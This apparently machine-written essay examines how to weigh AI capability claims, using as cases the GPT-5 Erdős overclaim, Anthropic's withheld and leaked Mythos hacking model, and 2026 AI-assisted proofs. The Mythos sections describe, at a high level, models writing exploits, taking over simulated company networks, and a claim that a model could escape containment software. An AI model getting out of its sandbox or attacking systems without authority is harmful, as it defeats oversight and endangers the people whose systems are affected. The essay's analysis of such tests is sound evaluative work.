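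The episode began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page for problem 339, and the model found a paper that solved it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted about this around 11 October. His post praised the model's literature search and put "solved" in quotation marks, explaining that someone had solved the problem 20 years earlier. Sawhney and Mark Sellke then searched for solutions to every problem marked open. Scientific American reports that Sellke had recently taken leave from a university to work at OpenAI. The wording of the next two messages in the table comes from eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025).

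| Message | What it told readers | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck's first post | GPT-5 Pro "solved" a problem by finding that someone else had solved it | Nothing important |
| Sellke's post | GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more | That the solutions were already in print, which readers had to know from the context |
| Post by Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science | GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all open for decades | That "open" described a listing on a website |

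Each message stays close to the one before. "Listed as open" is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know the website could easily take it to mean "unsolved". "Found solutions" is also literally true, since a person can find a solution in a library. According to The Decoder, Bubeck used that phrase too in a later post. Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, puts the audience for that post at 100,000. All three men worked for the company that made the model and were describing the same searches, so a reader who saw three posts had only one source of evidence.

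Bloom replied to Weil that the claim was "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that GPT-5 had found references Bloom hadn't known about. The claim was discredited within hours. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Bubeck also deleted a post and said that people had misunderstood it. Marcus didn't know anyone who believed him. Bubeck had described the search accurately in his first post a few days earlier, so carelessness is a better explanation for the overclaiming than a plan to deceive.

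Some people who corrected the story then made the opposite mistake. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But GPT-5 had cited other people's papers, some of them very hard to find. The paper that settled problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The solution to problem 1043 was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* confirms the ten solved problems but counts ten cases of partial progress, while the posts counted eleven. It also reports that GPT-5 contributed a new idea to problem 848, which Sawhney and Sellke then solved with help from suggestions others had posted online.

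Olson's description does fit the collection's "cautionary tale". Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty attempts, it produced an elegant proof. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon, whom GPT-5 hadn't mentioned, had published the same proof nearly three years earlier.

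Mathematicians became more careful after October, but the mistake was easy to repeat. When another AI solution appeared in late November, Kevin Buzzard asked on the Lean community (2025) forum for someone to check the problem's wording and the literature "before everyone goes crazy". On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge student, announced that an AI had solved problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had already published a resolution in 1977. Barreto had qualified his claim with "to the best of our knowledge", and he admitted the error at once.

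### What the press adds

Journalists could break such a chain by checking the original evidence, but much AI coverage starts from what companies announce. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the University of Oxford examined eight months of reporting on AI by six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Those figures predate ChatGPT, and an article about a product can still be critical, but they suggest that companies strongly influence which claims the public hears.

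News stories can also depend on one another. The Decoder reported Weil's mistake early. *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math* (Ha, 2025), a short TechCrunch item, cited The Decoder, and *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* (Landymore), in Futurism, cited both earlier stories. A reader of all three might think that three newsrooms had investigated, when the later two drew on the first. Retelling can also correct an error. The Decoder misquoted Bloom as writing "misinterpretation", which makes it sound as if readers were at fault, but Ha and Landymore both correctly quoted the word as "misrepresentation".

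In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how ChatGPT became hyped between November 2022 and August 2024, using company websites, statements by 17 prominent technology figures and articles in The New York Times. Bareis argues that a few privileged speakers and an excited press reinforced each other, and that the audience took part by passing the claims on. The coverage's themes included the strangeness of chatbots and a battle between technology giants, both of which reporters could write about without finding out what a chatbot can do.

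Bareis found the 17 people partly by following their references to one another. They are therefore unlikely to be independent sources, but this method can't show how often people who talk about AI cite one another. The study also starts by defining hype as exaggerated and implausible, so it is better evidence of how claims spread than of which ones were false.

Retelling favours successes even when every story is accurate. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that failed attempts at Erdős problems rarely get published while successes go viral. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* cites a database of such attempts in which AI succeeded only 1 or 2% of the time.

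### The same tests for sceptics

After Bloom's correction, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a joke about it. Both ran research at companies that competed with OpenAI, and neither remark added evidence about what GPT-5 had done. It would therefore be a mistake to count three experts against Weil, just as it would be to count three OpenAI employees for him. Bloom was right, and readers could easily verify his point from the dates on the old papers.

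Some sceptics also have an audience that expects scepticism. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, the hosts of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2026), tell listeners that they find the worst AI hype and "pop it with the sharpest needles". Because the show selects the worst claims, its episodes can show that particular claims are bad, but they can't show what share of AI claims are bad, however many episodes there are.

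Suppose a critic of this kind would attack an exaggerated announcement with probability 0.95 and a sound one with probability 0.8. An attack should lower the minister's belief that the announcement is sound only from 30% to about 27%. If the critic conceded that it was sound, her belief should rise to about 63%. These figures apply only when all she knows is whether the critic attacked. If he points to a flaw she can check, such as a paper from 1961, his reputation and his audience hardly matter.

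Bloom's opinions are more informative than most because some have been favorable to AI and others unfavorable. In the same exchange with OpenAI, he called GPT-5's literature search "already useful and impressive enough". In 2026 he helped design a test of what AI can't yet do, choosing 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems these problems and a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Bloom has a stake too, since AI companies' attention has made his website far better known. But the test requires a computer-checked proof, so his opinion of AI doesn't affect whether an answer counts.

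## Do leaks and withheld models show greater capability?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it described as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Many people had already heard of the model because a draft of the announcement had leaked twelve days earlier. Anthropic gave only about fifty organisations access, so most experts had to form an opinion of the model without trying it.

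### Why scarce things seem better

The psychologist Timothy Brock proposed commodity theory in 1968, which holds that people value a thing more when it is harder to get. Worchel, Lee and Adewole tested it in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (1975) by having students rate cookies. Some students saw a plentiful supply and others saw only a few. For some, the supply shrank during the experiment, and the researchers told them the cause was either an accident or high demand.

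Across two experiments, 200 students rated scarce cookies higher than plentiful ones. The ratings were higher still when the cookies had only just become scarce, especially if they were scarce because other people wanted them. Worchel and colleagues suspected that reactance, the urge to get back a choice one has lost, explained part of the effect. But Cialdini notes in *Influence* that the students didn't think the scarce cookies tasted any better.

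*Scarcity and Consumer Choice Behavior* (Verhallen, 1982) reports two more experiments on the theory. They gave some support to the idea that shortages caused by the market raise value more than other shortages do, though the evidence for that difference isn't strong overall. These are old studies of cheap goods, so they can't show how a government will react to an AI model, but they do suggest that people can want a thing more without judging it to be better. The students could taste the cookies, whereas someone who can't try a model may mistake wanting it for a reason to think it is good.

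A shortage can be evidence of quality if demand caused it. If a bakery sells out of one kind of cookie, other customers have probably tried it and liked it. But when a company limits the supply itself, the shortage is evidence only of the company's beliefs and interests.

### What a leak adds

On 26 March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one was a draft blog post that called Claude Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

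Anthropic wrote this draft for the public, with headings and a publication date, so we can't assume, as we often do with leaks, that nobody chose the words to persuade us. That assumption is reasonable for an engineer's private message about a failed test. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the draft had two versions, identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other Capybara, so the company was apparently still choosing a brand name.

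The minister in the earlier examples should therefore treat the leaked draft like any other announcement. The official launch repeated the draft's claim, so it should change her belief further only if it added new evidence. The same applies to an Anthropic spokesperson's comment to Fortune after the leak that the model was "a step change".

The leaked files would have been much better evidence if they had included raw results, such as a log of every attempt the model made at a set of tasks. Engineers keep such logs to learn what needs fixing, so they have little reason to make the model look good, and anyone reading the log could count the failures. Readers would still need to know whether the log was complete, because a leaker can select evidence as easily as a company can.

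Anthropic blamed "human error" for the leak, which is believable because the other files included discarded banners, plans for a retreat for European chief executives, and an item whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anthropic was also about to present itself as an authority on security, so it had little to gain from failing to secure its own blog. The draft is equally weak evidence of capability whether it was leaked accidentally or deliberately.

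The drafts described the model as "very expensive for us to serve", and Anthropic planned to make it much more efficient before any general release. But when the company announced the restriction in April, it gave the danger as its only reason.

### GPT-2, withheld for nine months

Seven years earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI had held back a language model as a possible danger. It announced GPT-2, which wrote more convincing text than earlier systems, but released only a much smaller version. According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), OpenAI was concerned that people would use the full model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". People now remember the phrase "too dangerous to release", which is a much stronger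 claim.

Many academics in the field accused OpenAI of seeking media hype. Their criticism was reasonable on scientific grounds, since GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published months before. Howard thought they had missed how much the results would matter to people outside the field. He estimated that another organisation could build its own copy for about $100,000, though this would probably take at least a couple of months, giving others a little time to prepare.

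In May 2019 OpenAI began releasing larger and larger versions of GPT-2, and it published the full model in November. By then the feared harms hadn't appeared and alternatives were available, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

OpenAI was right that GPT-2 wrote better text than its predecessors. The company's tentative warning about the danger now looks too pessimistic, although delaying the release may have prevented some misuse. The case is therefore some reason to doubt a developer's next forecast of harm, but much less reason to doubt its next claim about what a model can do.

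### What Anthropic announced in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of a programme to secure important software. Eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company set aside up to $100 million of free use for them, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to sell equally capable models once it could block their most dangerous output.

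A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a program's security, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities and at writing exploits, and that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Outsiders couldn't check most of these. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, said that software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and that publishing details of the rest would be irresponsible. For some unpublished findings they instead printed a hash, a short code computed from a document so that nobody can feasibly write a different document with the same code. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute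 the hash and confirm that the company had the document in April.

A hash proves nothing about a document's contents until the document is published. Carlini and colleagues themselves pointed out that the files could be empty. But they promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, which would have made a bluff risky.

The estimate of how many flaws were serious relied on a sample. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. If the remaining reports were equally accurate, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But Anthropic sent the contractors the reports that looked most serious, so the 198 may not be typical.

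Anthropic disclosed more about failed attempts than most companies do in demonstrations. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues warned that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight.

### 181 exploits and two flaws

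In the announcement's most striking comparison, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A reader could easily take this to mean that Mythos Preview had found 181 ways to break into Firefox.

According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview received 50 groups of crashes that Opus had already found and had five attempts at each, or 250 in all. Its 181 successes are a rate of about 72%, and nearly all of them used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. The test also left out some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox, which limits the damage an attacker can do.

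When Anthropic removed the two flaws and repeated the test, the rate of complete success fell to 4.4%. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, Wiblin (2026) told listeners that the model could use a Firefox flaw to do "something really bad" 72% of the time. *Against Credulous AI Hype* criticises Wiblin for leaving out the lower figure. The criticism is fair, because an attack that works only without the sandbox wouldn't succeed against an ordinary user's browser, and a success rate that depends on two flaws doesn't apply to other flaws.

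The comparison with Opus is still sound, because Opus had the same two flaws available and rarely managed to use them. *Section 3*, a transcription of the system card's charts, also gives rates that include partial success, where the model gains some control over the program. These rates are 84% for Mythos Preview and 15% for Opus on the full test, and 85% and 8% without the two flaws. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could fully exploit four flaws, while Opus could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus at this task, but weak evidence that it could break into an up-to-date Firefox.

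The critical post also raises the possibility that the model learned about the two flaws during training. Memory can help in such tests. Carlini and colleagues found that when the model attacked known flaws in the Linux operating system, it sometimes referred to published explanations of how to exploit them.

In June Anthropic reported a test designed to avoid this problem by using flaws in Firefox and Windows that became public after the models' training data ended. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview could turn such flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. Anthropic ran the test itself, but memory is unlikely to explain the result.

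### Publicity or restraint?

A warning about a product can also advertise it. An investor who hears "Our model could break into any bank" may care more about the model's capability than the danger. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls this routine "Scare, hype, release". He notes that people who worked on the GPT-2 announcement later founded Anthropic, that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the Mythos warning, and that the company put a Mythos model on sale two months later.

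Newport argues in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that AI models had been finding and exploiting flaws for years, and that Mythos might be little more than Opus tuned for a few benchmarks. Newport wants readers to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone can verify them, but the suggestion that Mythos was a retuned Opus also needs evidence.

The software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, but agreed that warnings about a model's dangers are a great way to create buzz. A commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype* doubted that calling a product dangerous is a natural way to sell it to businesses, and noted that Anthropic had also published long documents criticising its own model.

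Wiblin sees restricting Mythos as a sacrifice. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, and he thinks releasing Mythos would probably have pushed it into the hundreds of billions. That forecast assumes the extraordinary growth would have continued. Anthropic also kept some of the revenue Mythos would have earned, because customers who couldn't buy it could still buy Opus. And if Mythos was as expensive to run as the leaked drafts suggested, Anthropic may not have been able to offer it to everyone in April anyway.

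Lost revenue is also poor evidence of capability, because withholding a model costs more when the claim is true, which is the reverse of a costly signal. Suppose a few months of sales would bring in $4 billion for a superb model and $0.2 billion for a mediocre one, and withholding either brings publicity worth $1 billion. The developer of the mediocre model gains $0.8 billion by withholding it, while the developer of the superb one loses $3 billion. If money were all that mattered, only the developer of the mediocre model would withhold it.

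Letting outsiders test the model makes bluffing riskier. If exposure as a bluffer would cost $2 billion, the developer of the mediocre model would lose $1.2 billion by bluffing. Anthropic gave access to companies that sell rival models, such as Google, and to British government testers. Another commenter on the same post argued that outsiders would quickly expose a company that had invented its findings. Anthropic's decision to give these testers access is therefore better evidence of the model's capability than its refusal to give access to others. If tests show that a model is valuable and its developer still gives up revenue by withholding it, the developer probably believes its own warning, unless it can't afford to run the model.

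The possible motives lead to different predictions, though more than one could be true:

| Main reason for withholding | What outside tests should find | When the restriction should end |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Little or no lead over models on sale | When it has attracted enough attention |
| Cost of running the model | No particular lead in hacking | When the model becomes cheaper to run |
| Fear of misuse | A clear lead in hacking | When safeguards can block the dangerous skills |

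Marcus treats the June release as proof of the publicity motive, but Anthropic had already announced in April that it hoped to sell such models. In June it released one new model in two forms, as its system card explains. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that limited its help with risky tasks, while Claude Mythos 5 remained restricted. Marcus was right that anyone could now pay to use the model, but Anthropic had tried to keep the model's most dangerous skills out of Fable 5.

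In December 2026 Anthropic still restricts Mythos. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, while the public can use the same underlying model with safeguards as Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens for the restricted version, about a third of the original price of Mythos Preview. Cost may have been one reason to withhold the first model, but it can't explain why the restriction remains. Continued fear of misuse is a better explanation.

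### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview in April. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also describes a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to do it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

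In May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second simulation, of industrial control systems, which no model had completed before, including the earlier version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

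In ten attempts each, two models that both had a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The company network results alone therefore don't prove that the newer version was better than the earlier one or than GPT-5.5. The industrial simulation results make both conclusions more likely.

These simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because the model started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Wiblin went much further, claiming that the model "can break into almost any computer on Earth".

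Wiblin also argued that a useful version of the model could probably escape from any software built to contain it. The system card gives some evidence against this, because an early version found no new way out when outside testers put it in a properly configured and updated sandbox. But such tests can understate a model's ability. AISI limited the computing used in each attempt, and results were still improving as the model approached the limit.

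### Was it better at writing exploits?

The most thorough comparison with other models is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), reaching in April a level that the trend predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, but Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

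Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal, which Epoch AI attributed partly to confusion between the two versions. Some published scores were for the early version, so they didn't measure the capability of the model that the partners were using.

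Older benchmarks also understated the difference because the best models were already near the maximum score. Newport calls the improvement on the CyberGym benchmark, from Opus's 66.6% to Mythos Preview's 83.1%, solid but incremental. However, Epoch AI found that about 5% of the software flaws in CyberGym were described too vaguely, which would put the highest fair score at about 95%. Opus was about 28 points below that ceiling and Mythos Preview about 12. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a larger gap between the leading models.

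Epoch AI's index includes some scores from tests that developers ran on their own models, and one of the large jumps came from an Anthropic benchmark. But AISI's simulations and two of the newer benchmarks also showed large improvements. These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits.

### Was it better at finding flaws?

The evidence for a similar leap in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times the baseline, in May. But these organisations were also searching harder, with help from Anthropic's free credits. An older model might have produced the same increase by May if the organisations had used it to search 3.6 times as much and the extra searching had been equally productive.

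Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. This makes the April claim of "thousands" more believable, but it doesn't show how many Opus would have found with the same budget.

The partners' reports were mostly favourable. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but noted that it hadn't discovered any new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks claimed that AI had done a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks, but its claim covered models from several companies. Amazon Web Services found Mythos Preview better than earlier models. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models, and all the partners had been offered free use. Mozilla's report is the most informative because it is specifically about Mythos Preview and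 includes a limitation.

A scan with Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. curl's maintainers checked them and accepted only one, of low severity. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

This result is better evidence about curl than about Mythos. Earlier AI tools had already led to more than two hundred fixes in curl's code in less than a year. If very few flaws remained, a good tool and an excellent one would both find very little. Epoch AI also concludes that AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos, which is a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was a great leap.

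The security firm AISLE reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. Newport presented this as two findings, one from the head of the AI company Hugging Face and one from AISLE's Stanislav Fort. A reader pointed out that both came from the same experiment, in which AISLE had shown the models the faulty section of code, often with hints. Recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a whole program. AISLE described the results as an upper limit on how well the small models would do on their own.

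The security firm XBOW made a more useful comparison. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 in XBOW's tests, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code. But XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost. Mythos Preview was therefore probably better than Opus at finding flaws, but not always the best choice for a defender with a fixed budget.

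Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious. Both could matter a great deal, because people still have to check what the model reports.

### Newer models since June

Anthropic's Logan Graham predicted in the spring that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" compared with newer models. Results published since June support this. On CyScenarioBench, a test in which models must carry out complete attacks, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April, scored 29%, and Mythos 5 scored 37%. Anthropic reports 62% for Mythos 5.1 and 76% for Mythos 5.2. Its Opus 5.5 scored 68% with the safeguards switched off, more than twice Mythos Preview's score.

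These are Anthropic's own figures, and they depend on its version of the test not having changed much. The company also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, but notes that each developer's results are based on different tasks, so they can't be used to tell which company is ahead.

None of these scores shows whether such models can attack a well-defended network, a question AISI left open in April. In May, AISI announced that it was adding active defences to its simulations.

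## What remains open once an AI discovery has been verified?

Outsiders who can't use a withheld model can still check a proof that it wrote. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced one famous mathematical result after another, several of them from unreleased models, and the most famous ones were correct. Mathematicians spent much of the year arguing about them anyway, because checking a proof settles only the first of five questions about a discovery:

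- Is it correct?
- Is it new?
- How much did people contribute?
- How many other attempts failed?
- Does it show a general ability?

### Why a checked proof needs little discount

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. The announcement was a very casual social media post, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The conjecture concerned maps, built from polynomials, that send each point of a space to another point. It said that such a map is always reversible if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near a point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped find this counterexample:

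F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Anyone can confirm by hand that F sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so F cannot be reversed. The determinant takes longer to work out, but it is −2 everywhere. F therefore meets the Jacobian conjecture's condition but has no inverse, which makes the conjecture false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, called the verification "extremely quick" but thought brute force highly unlikely to find such a map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program on the day it was announced.

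Alpöge worked for the company that made the model and announced the result in a joke on social media rather than a careful publication, but neither fact affects whether the formula works. Suppose a check passes 95% of correct results and 0.1% of wrong ones. Passing it then has a likelihood ratio of 950, which would raise the belief of the minister in the earlier examples from 30% to 99.8%. Whether she first gave the announcement a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or ignored it changes her final belief by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A company that wants attention may announce more results, but its desire for attention doesn't make a false result more likely to pass the check.

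Longer proofs take more work to check. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős found a grid arrangement with slightly more than *n* pairs. If the number of pairs is written as a power of *n*, the exponent falls towards 1 as the grid grows, and Erdős believed that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. Nine mathematicians from outside the company checked the proof and published a simpler version, Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). In their version the exponent stays above 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed margin is enough to refute the conjecture.

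OpenAI employees had asked at least one of the nine, Daniel Litt, to check the proof. Such a request would weaken an ordinary endorsement, but anyone with the training can repeat this check. Two groups have also independently translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. According to *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes one of the translations, both assumed the same two older theorems without proving them.

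Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that once Lean has checked a proof, people only have to confirm that the statement it checked is the theorem mathematicians had in mind. This is usually much easier than checking the proof. For example, the results OpenAI released on 6 October included a theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but the statement in Lean takes nine lines.

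That release contained 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics. Proofs without a certificate deserve a little more caution, especially when they depend on one another. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, for instance, relied on two other new results in the release that nobody had yet confirmed. If each of three linked proofs has a 95% chance of being right, there is about an 86% chance that all three are right.

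### New theorems, older ideas

The theorems of 2026 were new, unlike the solutions GPT-5 found in old papers in October 2025. This time the complaints were about the ideas behind the proofs.

The unit distance proof replaced Erdős's grid with an endless sequence of ever larger number systems. Using such a sequence was new to this problem, but mathematicians already knew how to build them and had used them elsewhere. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, objected that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related work. Readers assume that a human who omits such a citation didn't know the work, but they can't assume this of a model trained on much of the literature.

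The complaints grew louder in August, when OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company originally said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reports two objections. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that the result on packing high-dimensional balls depended on an argument that OpenAI's paper presented as its own but that came from a 2016 paper Miller had co-written. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge pointed out that the key step in OpenAI's proof about infinite groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

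Miller called the omissions deliberate and spoke of research misconduct. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit, and blamed "the big PR machine". Fournier-Facio's explanation fits the evidence better, since a model can reproduce an argument without recording where it came from, and OpenAI later corrected its description of the problems. But OpenAI had put its name on the paper, so it was responsible for the missing credit in either case.

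"No progress for a decade" also overstated the model's capability. It implied that the model had started where everyone else was stuck, but in at least one case people had recently worked out most of the parts of the result. The model was still the first to put them together. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both of the earlier papers on groups, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

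### What people contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof, checked in Lean, that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

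About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once and finished it 88 hours after the effort began, but people decided where to search and when to concentrate the effort. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how. Staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems and set agents to work on all the open ones. They gave some groups the versions of the question that would require a proof and others the versions that would require a disproof. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, staff used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to gather the best insights from each group and share them with the others.

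The broad strategy also came from people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years studying how an outside force could make a fluid break down. Most experts left the force out of the equations, according to Scientific American. The pair's method had produced breakdowns only with badly behaved forces. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two the heroes of the story.

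Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, in a personal collaboration, had taken up the same approach with the help of several companies' models. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published a breakdown for the frictionless equations with a smooth force. They had used OpenAI's tools for some of the work, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had benefited from it, though he said he didn't know. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It thought it unlikely that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but acknowledged that it couldn't rule this out. It credited the pair with solving the frictionless problem with a force first, and noted that its own agents had solved the version without one.

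Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents the dispute as a question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The dispute matters less for judging what the model can do, because even if some of the pair's ideas had reached it, the pair had no proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations that it could copy. The agents would have done less than OpenAI's account suggests, but still something nobody had done before.

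Most of the October results needed far less direction. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI saying that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues note that the most celebrated result, the theorem about the zeta function, didn't come from the standard procedure. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't see how much help the other prompts contained.

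### Counting the failures

When OpenAI announced its ten advances in August, Willison (2026) noticed that it hadn't said how many problems the model had failed to solve. The company estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in all, or $200 each, but this covered only the successes. If the model had solved one problem in ten, and each failure had cost as much as each success, the total cost per solution would have been about $2,000.

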